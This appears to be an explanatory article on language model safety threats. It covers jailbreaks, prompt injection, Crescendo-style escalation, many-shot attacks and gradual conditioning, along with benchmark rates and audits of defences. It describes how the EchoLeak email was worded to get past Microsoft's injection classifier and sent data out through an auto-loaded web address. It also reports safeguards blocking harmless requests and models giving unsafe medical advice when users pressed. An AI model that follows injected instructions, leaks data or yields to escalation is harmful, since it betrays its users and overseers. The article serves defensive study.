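# Gradual conditioning and explicit instruction attacks as threats to language model safety

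## How earlier text steers a language model, and what counts as an attack

Explicit instruction attacks and gradual conditioning are two ways text can make a language model behave in ways its developer tried to prevent. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. An explicit instruction attack is an input containing an instruction meant to make the model break its rules or go against its user's wishes. Gradual conditioning is a change in the model's judgement or manner that comes from accumulated content, such as stories, arguments and confidences, without any instruction to misbehave.

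Most research on the safety of language models concerns attacks that use explicit instructions. The name for the other threat, "gradual semantic conditioning", is more recent. It comes from a June 2026 paper, *Bad company corrupts good morals*, in which Yu, Ma and colleagues had models read long runs of bleak stories and then tested their moral judgement. Both threats are possible because a chat model computes each answer from all the text in front of it, not just the latest message.

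### What a model reads before each answer

The text in front of a model is called the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, defines it as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, and compares it to working memory. In current Claude models it holds up to a million tokens, enough for several long novels. Every message and reply stays in the window until the conversation outgrows it. The software around the model then either drops the oldest turns or replaces them with a summary.

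The model's only record of the conversation is the text it is sent. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, describes the basic interface as stateless, meaning that the application sends the whole conversation again with each new message. OpenAI likewise calls each request to its models "independent and stateless". The model reads the chat afresh every time, including its own earlier replies, which reach it as text like any other.

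The same question can get different answers depending on what came before it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes p(y | x) for the probability of answer y when someone asks question x in a fresh chat, and p(y | x, c) for its probability when x comes after accumulated text c. This accumulated text is the interaction history, meaning everything said, read or stored before the present request that the model still takes as input. Drift is the measured change in behaviour between the start of an interaction and a later point.

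Users usually want the two probabilities to differ. Someone who mentioned a nut allergy twenty messages ago should get a different dinner recipe from someone who did not. The difference is a problem when c is irrelevant to the question but still changes the answer. If a user describes a miserable week at work, the model should use a gentler tone, but it should not change its view on whether stealing from a neighbour is wrong.

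Earlier text steers a model without changing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities. The weights come from training and stay fixed during a chat. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) separates a learning phase, which produces the model, from an inference phase, which takes a prompt, a context and the finished model and returns a result. It classes attacks in the inference phase as transient because their effect lasts only as long as the session. The effect of earlier text should also disappear once that text is gone, unless the product stores notes from one chat and loads them into the next.

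In safety training, developers take a model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on example conversations and ratings of its answers, to make helpful replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. In one variant, the model criticises and revises its own drafts against a written list of principles. Guardrails are separate controls that operate while the model is in use: input filters, output moderation, checks against outside sources, limits on which tools the model may use, and human review. According to Yu and colleagues, input and output filters protect only partially against jailbreaks.

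Neither layer firmly separates text the model should obey from text it should only take into account. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a database engine can keep commands and data apart, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions over a user's, and a user's over the contents of a web page, but this training produces a strong tendency that enough text of the right kind can outweigh.

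### Three kinds of influence

Imagine a public library with a chatbot that helps readers choose detective novels. Its developer has trained it never to reveal the murderer.

Suppose a reader sends a single message telling the chatbot to forget its rule and name the culprit. This is a jailbreak, a type of explicit instruction attack in which a user tries to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The other main type is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that the model reads for its user. For example, the chatbot might open an online review for a reader, and the reviewer might have hidden a line in the page telling any chatbot to print the ending. The reader is then the victim of the attack. Villa and colleagues group jailbreaks and prompt injections under the term "instruction hijacking".

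A more patient reader wants the name from the start but first asks who was staying at the house, then who had no alibi, then which of those people stood to inherit, and continues until one name remains. This illustrates gradual escalation, which means pursuing a harmful request through a series of milder steps.

A third reader spends an hour telling the chatbot about disappointing novels, authors who cheat and wasted evenings. She never asks for an ending. Then she asks whether to finish the book on her bedside table. The chatbot would have encouraged her an hour earlier, but now it replies that endings are rarely worth the wait. The conversation has changed its advice without making it break its rule, which is an example of gradual conditioning.

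The definition deliberately does not require intent. The disappointed reader was not trying to influence the chatbot with her complaints, but a rival bookseller could type exactly the same text to turn it against novels. Villa and colleagues classify harm without an attacker as a safety problem and harm from an attacker as a security problem; gradual conditioning can be either. Geng and colleagues also sort accumulated context by purpose, separating conversations in which another party tries to change the model's position from reading and research in which nobody does.

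Gradual escalation, by contrast, is defined by the attacker's goal, which makes it hard to recognise early, because a patient attacker's first few questions look exactly like a curious user's. The many-shot jailbreak is also hard to classify. It is a single very long input full of sample exchanges in which an assistant complies with everything, followed by a forbidden request. The request makes the input a jailbreak, but the examples are mostly what lead the model to comply, so explaining the attack requires an account of how examples affect a model.

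### Earlier text as evidence about a character

A language model that reads a few worked examples will usually treat the next case the same way, even though its weights have not changed. For example, after a list of countries, each followed by its capital, it will give the capital of the next country. This is called in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed an early explanation in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Documents are coherent over long stretches, so a model trained to predict them does better if it infers what kind of document it is reading. Given a list of examples, it infers the concept they share and continues accordingly. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with this kind of coherence, and two different types of neural network trained on it showed in-context learning.

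A language model can also use earlier text to infer what kind of person is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first round of training, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires representing the people in it. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant persona, which is the helpful, even-tempered character that a chat model presents by default. Before such training was common, developers could get a rudimentary assistant from text alone. One group placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's first message, and the model continued in the same character.

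*The persona selection model* proposes that training leaves a range of possible assistants, some far more probable than others, and that earlier conversation shifts these probabilities. On its account, many-shot jailbreaks work by giving the model overwhelming evidence that the character in this text complies with every request.

For two candidate characters, one safe and one unsafe, Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Each message multiplies the odds of the unsafe character by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that message in a conversation with the unsafe character divided by its probability in a conversation with the safe one. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 2 doubles them.

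### Ten small messages and one large one

In an idealised example with invented numbers, the odds of the unsafe character start at 1 to 1,000, and each message doubles them.

| Messages so far | Odds of the unsafe character | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 1,000 | 3% |
| 7 | 128 to 1,000 | 11% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 51% |
| 13 | 8,192 to 1,000 | 89% |

Ten messages bring the odds to about even, and so does one message that multiplies them by 1,024. The two histories therefore have the same effect on the next answer.

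A message-level defence, which checks one message or one answer at a time, would treat them very differently. A filter that blocks any message that multiplies the odds by 100 or more would stop the single large message but let all ten small ones through. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch the small ones, but it would also block a lot of innocent conversation, since many sad stories and cynical jokes must be slightly more likely to appear alongside an unpleasant character than a pleasant one. The table also shows that the change becomes visible late. Someone who tested the model after five messages would get an unsafe answer about one time in thirty, and could easily miss the change.

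Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a general result of this form in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component, which has a small initial weight α, and a well-behaved component, which has the rest. A second quantity, β, measures on a logarithmic scale how much each added sentence typical of the ill-behaved component shifts the weight towards it. If the two components are distinct enough, there is always a text that makes the whole model behave like the ill-behaved one. The length of that text in sentences is roughly log(1/α) divided by β, plus a term for how complete the change has to be. In the example above, log 1,000 divided by log 2 gives the ten messages.

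The number of doublings needed grows only with the logarithm of the unsafe character's rarity, which limits how much safety training can gain by making that character rarer. Making it a thousand times rarer, at 1 to 1,000,000, raises the number of doublings only from ten to twenty. Wolf and colleagues estimated that about three sentences would make a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 behave badly, and they observed something similar. Because nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, they used a copy they had trained to behave badly as a stand-in. They also found that β was about five times smaller in a model without safety training. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more sharply distinct, which would partly defeat the training's purpose.

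The table leaves out a more reassuring point from the same paper, which is that the model's own replies also enter the context window during a conversation. Early replies almost always come from the well-behaved character, so they count as evidence for it. If each of these replies halved the odds of the badly behaved character, ten user messages that each doubled those odds would leave them where they started, at 1 to 1,000. Wolf and colleagues prove that misalignment through conversation remains possible under their assumptions, but the user has to supply more text, in proportion to what the model has written. The protection presumably weakens once the replies begin to take on the new tone, because they then count as evidence for the badly behaved character.

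A second correction is to the doubling, which slowed as examples accumulated in tests of three small open models, chiefly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions about itself as a particular character would, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They then recorded the probability that the next answer would fit the character. It stayed low for a while, rose steeply and levelled off, as the table predicts. But the logarithm of the odds grew in proportion to the number of examples raised to a power below one. If the power were one half (a value chosen here for easy arithmetic), the earlier example would need a hundred messages instead of ten.

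With this discount, the Bayesian formula's predictions for data left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the models' actual probabilities. The formula could also predict how many examples it would take for a model to switch from one character to the other. Bigelow and colleagues note that a sudden change past some threshold of context matters for safety. They also acknowledge that they considered only two alternatives at a time, that the formula describes averages better than single runs, and that they have not yet tried larger models.

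The persona account does not explain some attacks well. Researchers have used automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see why gibberish would be evidence of a compliant character. Marks and colleagues suspect that these strings exploit faults in the underlying model and disrupt its portrayal of the assistant. They leave open how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains.

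The gap is larger for gradual conditioning. In Bigelow and colleagues' main experiments, the context consisted of dozens of examples in which the assistant had apparently answered as a psychopath. Wolf and colleagues likewise used text typical of the bad behaviour they wanted to produce. A user's account of being bullied at school contains no examples of the assistant behaving badly. It may still shift the odds, since bitter stories get bitter replies more often than cheerful stories do, but the likelihood ratio could be 2, or 1.01, or below 1 if the story mostly leads the model to reply as a kind listener would. The theory allows any of these values, and only experiments with stories can determine which is correct.

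## Prompt injection, and why safety work centres on explicit instructions

An explicit instruction attack is easier to study than a run of bitter stories because the attacker's aim is visible in the text. Researchers have also shown in widely used products how much damage such an attack could do. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security made public in June 2025.

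### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the employee's mail, files and chats. For each question, it searches these for relevant passages and puts them in the context window with the question. The search includes mail from strangers.

An attacker could therefore send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. If she later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search could bring the email into the context window together with confidential material. The instructions told Copilot to find sensitive information and include it in a web address in its answer. Her browser requested that address automatically, as browsers do for images on a page, and the request carried the information out of the company. The attack could expose anything Copilot could read on her behalf, including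 documents on the company's shared drives.

Copilot followed the email's instructions because a language model does not keep commands apart from data, the weakness David C describes. Microsoft had also run a classifier over incoming text to spot injections and restricted external links and images. The email got past the classifier because it was phrased as advice to a human recipient and never mentioned an AI assistant. The researchers also found gaps in the restrictions on links and images.

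Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and repaired it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said the flaw had affected no customers. The repair closed this route, but the model still had no firm boundary between commands and data.

That boundary is hard to draw even in principle, because the same words can be an attack in one setting and a proper request in another. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email asking for details of a company's planned stock market listing, which may be legitimate if a colleague sent it and an attack if a stranger did. The user's request matters too. A line in a document saying to send a report to some address is only content if the user asked for a summary, but it is a command if the user asked the assistant to follow the document's instructions. The paper therefore classifies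 each injection together with the user's task and the system it enters.

### Why developers put these attacks first

Safety work centres on explicit instructions most obviously because they can cause severe and immediate harm. One email could have exposed a company's confidential documents in a single answer, and an attacker could have sent the same email to thousands of companies.

Investigators can also confirm that planted lines caused a leak by deleting them, asking the same question again and seeing no leak. Gradual conditioning is harder to trace, because when a model's behaviour has worsened over two hundred messages, deleting any one of them may change nothing.

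Whether an injection worked is nearly a yes-or-no question, because the data either left the company or did not. Jailbreaks can be harder to judge. After a researcher presented examples of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's general-access model of June 2026, the company replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. The rest, according to the company's account in SecurityWeek, contained only general information already public. Still, the dispute was about particular outputs, so a third party with access to the records could in principle settle it.

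Testers can run the same attack a thousand times on successive models and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. Developers can then work to lower that rate and use it to check whether a fix works. For example, a jailbreak technique that worked on Fable 5 prompted US export controls in 2026, and Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. A threat can't be measured this way until someone defines what counts as an instance of it.

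Only the first of these reasons concerns the size of the danger. The others concern how easily researchers can study it, and would hold even if slower influences did more harm overall.

### How the numbers became public

In 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat wrote that security teams had for years treated prompt injection as a known but unquantified risk. Developers now publish the rates at which these attacks succeed in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Many of the tests come from Gray Swan, a security firm that specialises in attacking AI systems.

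An attacker can usually try more than once, so the more informative cards report the chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
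| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark as Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time and a hundred about 99%. The measured 63% is far lower, so some targets must have failed after a few attempts while others resisted many. A developer cannot work out how many of each there are from the single-attempt rate alone.

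The success of prompt injection depends as much on the setting as on the number of attempts, so a single overall rate would hide large differences. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any extra safeguards. When the model worked through a graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting, an attacker with 200 attempts had a 57.1% chance of getting through at least once, even with safeguards on.

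By July 2026, attack success rates on Gray Swan's test were much lower for some models, though not for all. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the comparison from Anthropic's card. Opus 5's rate was 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's improvement on this test took several model generations of measuring and retraining.

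It is less certain how far benchmark results extend beyond the test. Chang and colleagues sorted the cases in nine injection benchmarks along nine dimensions, such as whether the instruction is visible to the user, whether it takes effect only under some condition, and whether it is split across several documents. Most of the benchmarks covered only a small part of this range. Even with all nine combined, 13% of the possible pairings of categories had no test case. When the researchers altered 40 existing cases to fill chosen gaps, some attacks that had failed in their original form succeeded. Thousands of test cases may therefore cover only a few kinds of attack, all of which involve an instruction.

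### What each defence looks for

Instruction ranking trains a model to follow the higher authority when two instructions conflict. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to do something else. During training, the developer rewards the model for summarising the page and ignoring that instruction. The model learns to rank the developer above the user and the user above the web page, but this ranking is useful only when there are two instructions to compare. If a user types a long account of a bad marriage, the account contains no lower-ranking instruction for the model to ignore.

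Refusal training instead teaches a model to recognise and refuse forbidden kinds of request. Resistance to jailbreaks depends heavily on this training and does not improve with every release. In September 2026 OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. The company then reported regressions in jailbreak resistance for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said it had adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the plain reporting and judged that the adjustment had only partly fixed the problem.

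Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, shows a milder version of the same pattern. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz noted that its scores for harmless behaviour had slipped somewhat, though most remained very high. He suspected that in many of the failures the model was right and the grading rubric wrong.

Classifiers are separate models that check the main model's inputs or outputs. An input classifier looks for hidden commands or dangerous subjects, and an output classifier looks for forbidden content. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which examine the numbers a model computes internally. When a classifier in Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead.

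Safeguards also block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the first version's safeguards would sometimes do this, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These figures measure inconvenience to users, not how often attacks succeed, but Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

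A classifier is often much smaller than the main model, and Chang and colleagues point out that the main model may understand a language or an encoding that the classifier cannot read. A classifier that inspects each document separately can also miss an attack whose parts look harmless until the model combines them. To catch such an attack, the classifier may need to link sources and remember earlier text, which is partway to monitoring a whole conversation.

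Limits on permissions do not depend on anyone recognising the attack. The system tracks which text came from untrusted sources and restricts what the model may do after reading it. An assistant that has opened a stranger's email might be allowed to summarise it but need the user's approval to send anything outside the company. In EchoLeak, a complete restriction of this kind would have kept the data inside the company even though the model obeyed the injected instructions. OpenAI's March 2026 guidance takes this approach. As the security vendor Penligent summarises it, successful injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people with plausible stories, and developers should design systems to limit the damage when manipulation succeeds.

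Such limits make an assistant less useful, since untrusted text often contains what the user needs. An assistant that may not act on anything in a stranger's email cannot book the meeting the stranger proposes. The labels can also be wrong, or an attacker may be an insider whose mail the system trusts. And if an injection gets the assistant to save it to memory, the assistant may treat it as trusted text in a later session.

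The best results come from combining these methods. VentureBeat, citing the Opus 4.8 system card, reported that safeguards reduced the single-attempt success rate of attacks on the model in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%. For Opus 5 working in a web browser, the rate was 3.7% without safeguards and zero with them, across 129 test scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that one layer scanned incoming text for hidden instructions and another blocked dangerous actions, so an attacker had to beat both. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A fair sample is also hard to get, because real attackers choose whatever works.

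Of these defences, permissions are the most likely to help against gradual conditioning, because they work regardless of why the model misbehaves. An assistant that cannot send documents outside the company cannot leak them, even if conditioning has made it act bitter. Permissions help little when the harm comes from what the model says, such as bad advice to someone who trusts it.

### Six defences against attacks in ordinary language

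Many people run open models on their own computers, without the protective layers that a large company adds. They can install a ready-made defence that checks or alters each prompt before it reaches the model. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, tested six such defences against attacks written in fluent prose, such as role-plays and hypothetical scenarios. Most of the researchers behind these defences had developed and tested them against automated attacks, above all near-gibberish strings added to the end of a harmful request.

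Pratap and colleagues first wrote down the assumption each defence relies on and the results they would expect if that assumption failed. They then collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. An automated judge marked the answers, and three people checked some of its verdicts.

| Defence | How it works | What it assumes about attacks | Mean attack success rate |
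|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies and takes a majority vote on the answers | A few changed characters break them | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and runs a filter on what remains | The harmful request stands out once an added ending is gone | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the words, has the model fill the gaps, and votes over seven versions | Filling the gaps washes them out | 10.7% |
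| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords the prompt in seven ways and votes | They do not survive rewording | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks improbable text | They read like gibberish | 11.5% |
| Sequential monitor | Adds up signs of harm over four turns | Their turns score as more harmful than ordinary ones | 42.1%, on separate four-turn attacks |

None of the five single-message defences made much difference on average, for reasons that depend on what each defence assumes. Changing a few letters or rewording the text leaves a story about a lawless village intact. When Self-Denoised Smoothing hid part of a role-play prompt, the most natural way to fill the gaps was to restore the role-play. Erase-and-Check gave the same average whether it deleted the last tenth of the prompt or the last half, which suggests that the harmful meaning was not concentrated in one part of the prompt.

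The perplexity filter is the clearest case. Perplexity measures how poorly a reference model predicts a text. A value of 1,000 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 1,000 equally likely tokens. Nearly 90% of the machine-made strings from one well-known attack exceed that value. The prompts in the audit were at least as predictable as ordinary writing, and the filter flagged none of the 3,000 records. Its inventors had already warned that it fails on prompts written by people.

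The averages depend almost entirely on two models. With no defence, four of the six refused all 100 prompts, while Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 with 56. Someone choosing a model to run at home would gain more by picking one of those four than by adding any of these defences to Phi-4 or Granite 4.1.

Pratap and colleagues also argue that defences can make a model less safe. In 11 of the 30 pairings of a model with a single-message defence, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. The largest increase was for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, from 24% to 38%. They suggest that the random typing errors SmoothLLM adds disturb the surface features that trigger a refusal while leaving the request readable. This is plausible, but the evidence for the increase is weak, because its p-value is about 0.03 and one or two of 30 comparisons would reach that level by chance.

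The proposed cause cannot explain some of the other increases. Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter only let prompts through or block them, so neither should make a model comply with something it would otherwise refuse. But DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0% to 11% under Erase-and-Check. Variation between runs or errors by the automated judge would explain this better than the defence does. Self-Denoised Smoothing produced the largest improvement, halving Granite's rate from 56% to 28%, and this result is statistically much firmer than the one for Phi-4.

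The sixth defence, the sequential monitor, is the only one designed for whole conversations. In the version that Pratap and colleagues built, it keeps a running total G. After turn i it adds a score ℓ, the logarithm of how much likelier that turn is in a harmful conversation than in a harmless one, and it never lets the total fall below zero:

G_i = max(0, G_{i−1} + ℓ_i)

The monitor raises an alarm when G passes a threshold. This rule suits slow attacks well, because many small scores can add up to as much as one large one. It works only if the turns of an attack score above zero on average.

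In this test, the attackers split a harmful request into four polite steps. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of the conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak and in 15% of those that did not. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the monitor's rule, which adds up the scores of the steps, failed because each step scored like ordinary conversation.

A better scorer might improve the results. Half of the runs used a simple keyword scorer and half used a language model, and the published figures pool the two. The framework's inventors had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, where the individual steps were more suspicious. Their framework also didn't specify how to accumulate the evidence, so the auditors chose to use a running total. The result is stronger evidence against this combination of rule and scorer than against monitoring conversations in general.

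The audit also provides little evidence about the large commercial models, because it left out output classifiers and further safety training, two of the methods their developers rely on most. In one respect it was an easy test of the defences, since the attackers took their prompts from public collections and did not adapt them to the defence in use.

The audit's findings can be extended to gradual conditioning by analogy. Sad or cynical stories are fluent, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to block them. Rewording them or adding a few typing errors doesn't change their tone, and deleting the last story leaves the others in place. If these defences cannot detect a harmful request inside a role-play, they are unlikely to detect an influence that involves no request.

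The analogy does not extend to the model's answer. Every attack in the audit had a forbidden goal, such as instructions for making a drug, so the judge could mark the final answer as a success or a failure. An output classifier could have done the same. But when an hour of complaints leads a library chatbot to tell a reader that endings are rarely worth the wait, the answer breaks no rule and is unremarkable on its own. Detecting the change requires comparing that answer with the one the chatbot would have given in a fresh chat, which none of the six defences does.

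## Tests in which a user escalates or persists over many turns

The four-step attacks that mostly got past the sequential monitor were a short form of gradual escalation. The best-known longer form is Crescendo, which Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described in 2024. The attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards a forbidden request in small steps, building on the model's answers.

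Researchers have since measured how much more often models fail over a conversation than in reply to a single message. The difference is often large, but it has two possible causes. A longer conversation gives the attacker more chances to succeed, and it also fills the context window with text that may change how the model answers. Only the second cause is relevant to gradual conditioning, so these tests provide evidence about it only when they separate the two.

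### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

In May 2026 the network equipment company Cisco published a test of 15 closed models (models whose weights are not public) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang (2026) report in *Proprietary Problems* that they sent each model 2,006 single prompts, about 30,000 in all. They also ran 6,986 attacks, across 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. A turn here is one user message and the model's answer.

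Most of the models did much worse over several turns. The attack success rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% on single prompts to 24.7% on multi-turn attacks, and for Gemini 3 Pro from 18.1% to 73.4%. Five Claude models failed on 2.2% to 3.6% of the single prompts and 11.2% to 16.2% of the multi-turn attacks. In a shorter account of the work, Cisco adds that in its earlier test of eight open-weight models, multi-turn rates were two to ten times as high as single-turn ones.

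The attacks followed five strategies, and their success depended much less on the strategy than on the model. Averaged across models, the success rate ranged from 20% for Crescendo-style escalation to 30% for role-play. Within each strategy, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

Turning on reasoning also made a large difference for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which can answer directly or reason at length first. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on. The rate for single prompts fell by less, from 34.2% to 24.0%. Reasoning may give the model a chance to work out where a conversation is heading, but the test was not designed to explain why the setting helps, and it covered only one model with such a switch.

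By contrast, Amazon's three Nova models had lower rates over several turns than on single prompts. Nova Micro's rate fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, Nova Lite's from 63.6% to 28.9%, and Nova 2 Lite's from 34.1% to 7.9%, the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models.

This is odd, because an attacker with several turns could always send the single prompt first and should do at least as well. The most likely explanation is that the two halves of the test contained different requests. Among the single prompts, models failed most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The multi-turn categories included murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. A model that readily swears but refuses to discuss violence would fail more often on the single prompts. Conley and Chang compare the two rates for the same model but not for the same requests, so each gap, including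 both GPT-5.4's ninefold rise and Nova's fall, combines the effect of a conversation with the effect of its subject.

### What plain repetition would achieve

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For Gemini 3 Pro, p is 0.181, so an attacker with five tries would succeed with probability 1 − 0.819^5, or about 63%, even if the conversation history had no effect. The middle column below shows the same calculation for other models.

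| Model | Single prompts, observed | Five independent tries, calculated | Multi-turn attacks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 13.0% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 21.6% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 63.2% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 24.0% | 74.6% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 87.5% | 7.9% |

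Five independent tries would produce nearly the whole observed increase for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok without reasoning, about four fifths of it for Gemini 3 Pro, and about half for GPT-5.4. Much of a rise from 2.7% to 24.7% could come from simply asking again.

The five tries are an assumption, since Conley and Chang do not give the number of turns in an attack. With ten tries, the calculated figure for GPT-5.4 would be 24%, almost exactly what they observed.

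Turns are not independent tries either, for several reasons with opposing effects. Some requests are much easier than others, as were some targets in the prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.5. If 18% of requests always worked on a model and the other 82% never did, five tries would succeed 18% of the time, the same as one. The early turns of an escalating conversation are also preparation, so a five-turn attack may contain only one or two real attempts. For both reasons, the formula overstates the effect of repetition.

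But an attacker who reads each refusal can write a better next message. The conversation history may also make the model more willing to comply, which is the effect of interest here. However, earlier refusals stay in the context window and may make the model more likely to refuse again. The observed rate combines all these effects, so it could match the formula closely by coincidence.

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) reports the failure rate at each turn in a test of medical advice. The test has 500 scripted conversations in which a user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks which medicine to take. Two follow-up messages pursue the same aim in different words, for example by asking what other people take. The researchers fixed all three messages in advance, so the user never adapts to the answers. They ran every conversation on eight models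 and had an automated judge label each answer. Two physicians checked a tenth of the conversations, and the judge agreed with their final labels 94% of the time.

The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of their first answers, 63.0% of their second and 53.1% of their third, and 71.6% of the conversations contained at least one unsafe answer. That last figure would have averaged only 57% if each model had made three independent attempts at its first-answer rate, so the follow-ups did more than repeat the question. But it would have been 82% if failures at the three turns, at their measured rates, had been independent. It was lower because failures clustered in the same conversations, which would happen if some cases were harder for the models.

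The repetition formula also fit some models better than others. It predicts 38% for Grok 4.3, close to the observed 35.6%, but 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, far below the observed 97.2%. Gemini's first answers were about as safe as the average, but it went on to give an unsafe answer in nearly every conversation.

### Search budget and strategy

Many automated attacks can abandon a failing conversation and start another, which further complicates the count of attempts. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this searching contributes to their success. It ran five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful requests against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two versions of Llama 3. In one condition, each attack kept its original settings and could use up to 50 exchanges. In the other, each attack had at most ten exchanges and could not restart.

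Some attacks depended heavily on the larger budget. With the smaller budget, the success rate of an attack that switches between many starting points fell from 65% to 31% on GPT-4o. The success rate of another, which uses several coordinated language models to plan the conversation, fell from 57% to 32% on GPT-5. Crescendo's success rate hardly changed, going from 74% to 79% on GPT-4o and staying between 24% and 25% on GPT-5, so its success does not come from trying many conversations until one works.

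The choice of judge had an even larger effect on some results. Each attack comes with its own automated judge, and some judges count a partly helpful answer as a success. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, one attack's success rate on GPT-4o dropped from 87% to 18%, and Crescendo's dropped from 74% to 65%. With both the smaller budget and the stricter judging, Crescendo succeeded on 67% of requests to GPT-4o and 18% of requests to GPT-5.

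Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts between the attacks. Replacing the part of Crescendo that writes the messages reduced its success far more than changing how it handled refusals or when it gave up. They suggest that Crescendo does well because it writes each message in response to the model's last answer, whereas some of the weaker attacks plan all their messages beforehand.

Crescendo may work because its earlier turns make the model more willing to comply, or only because they give the attacker the information needed to write a very good last message. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, because even the smaller budget allowed ten exchanges and the history stayed in place throughout. To tell them apart, one would need to send the same last message with and without the earlier conversation.

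### The same last message, with and without its history

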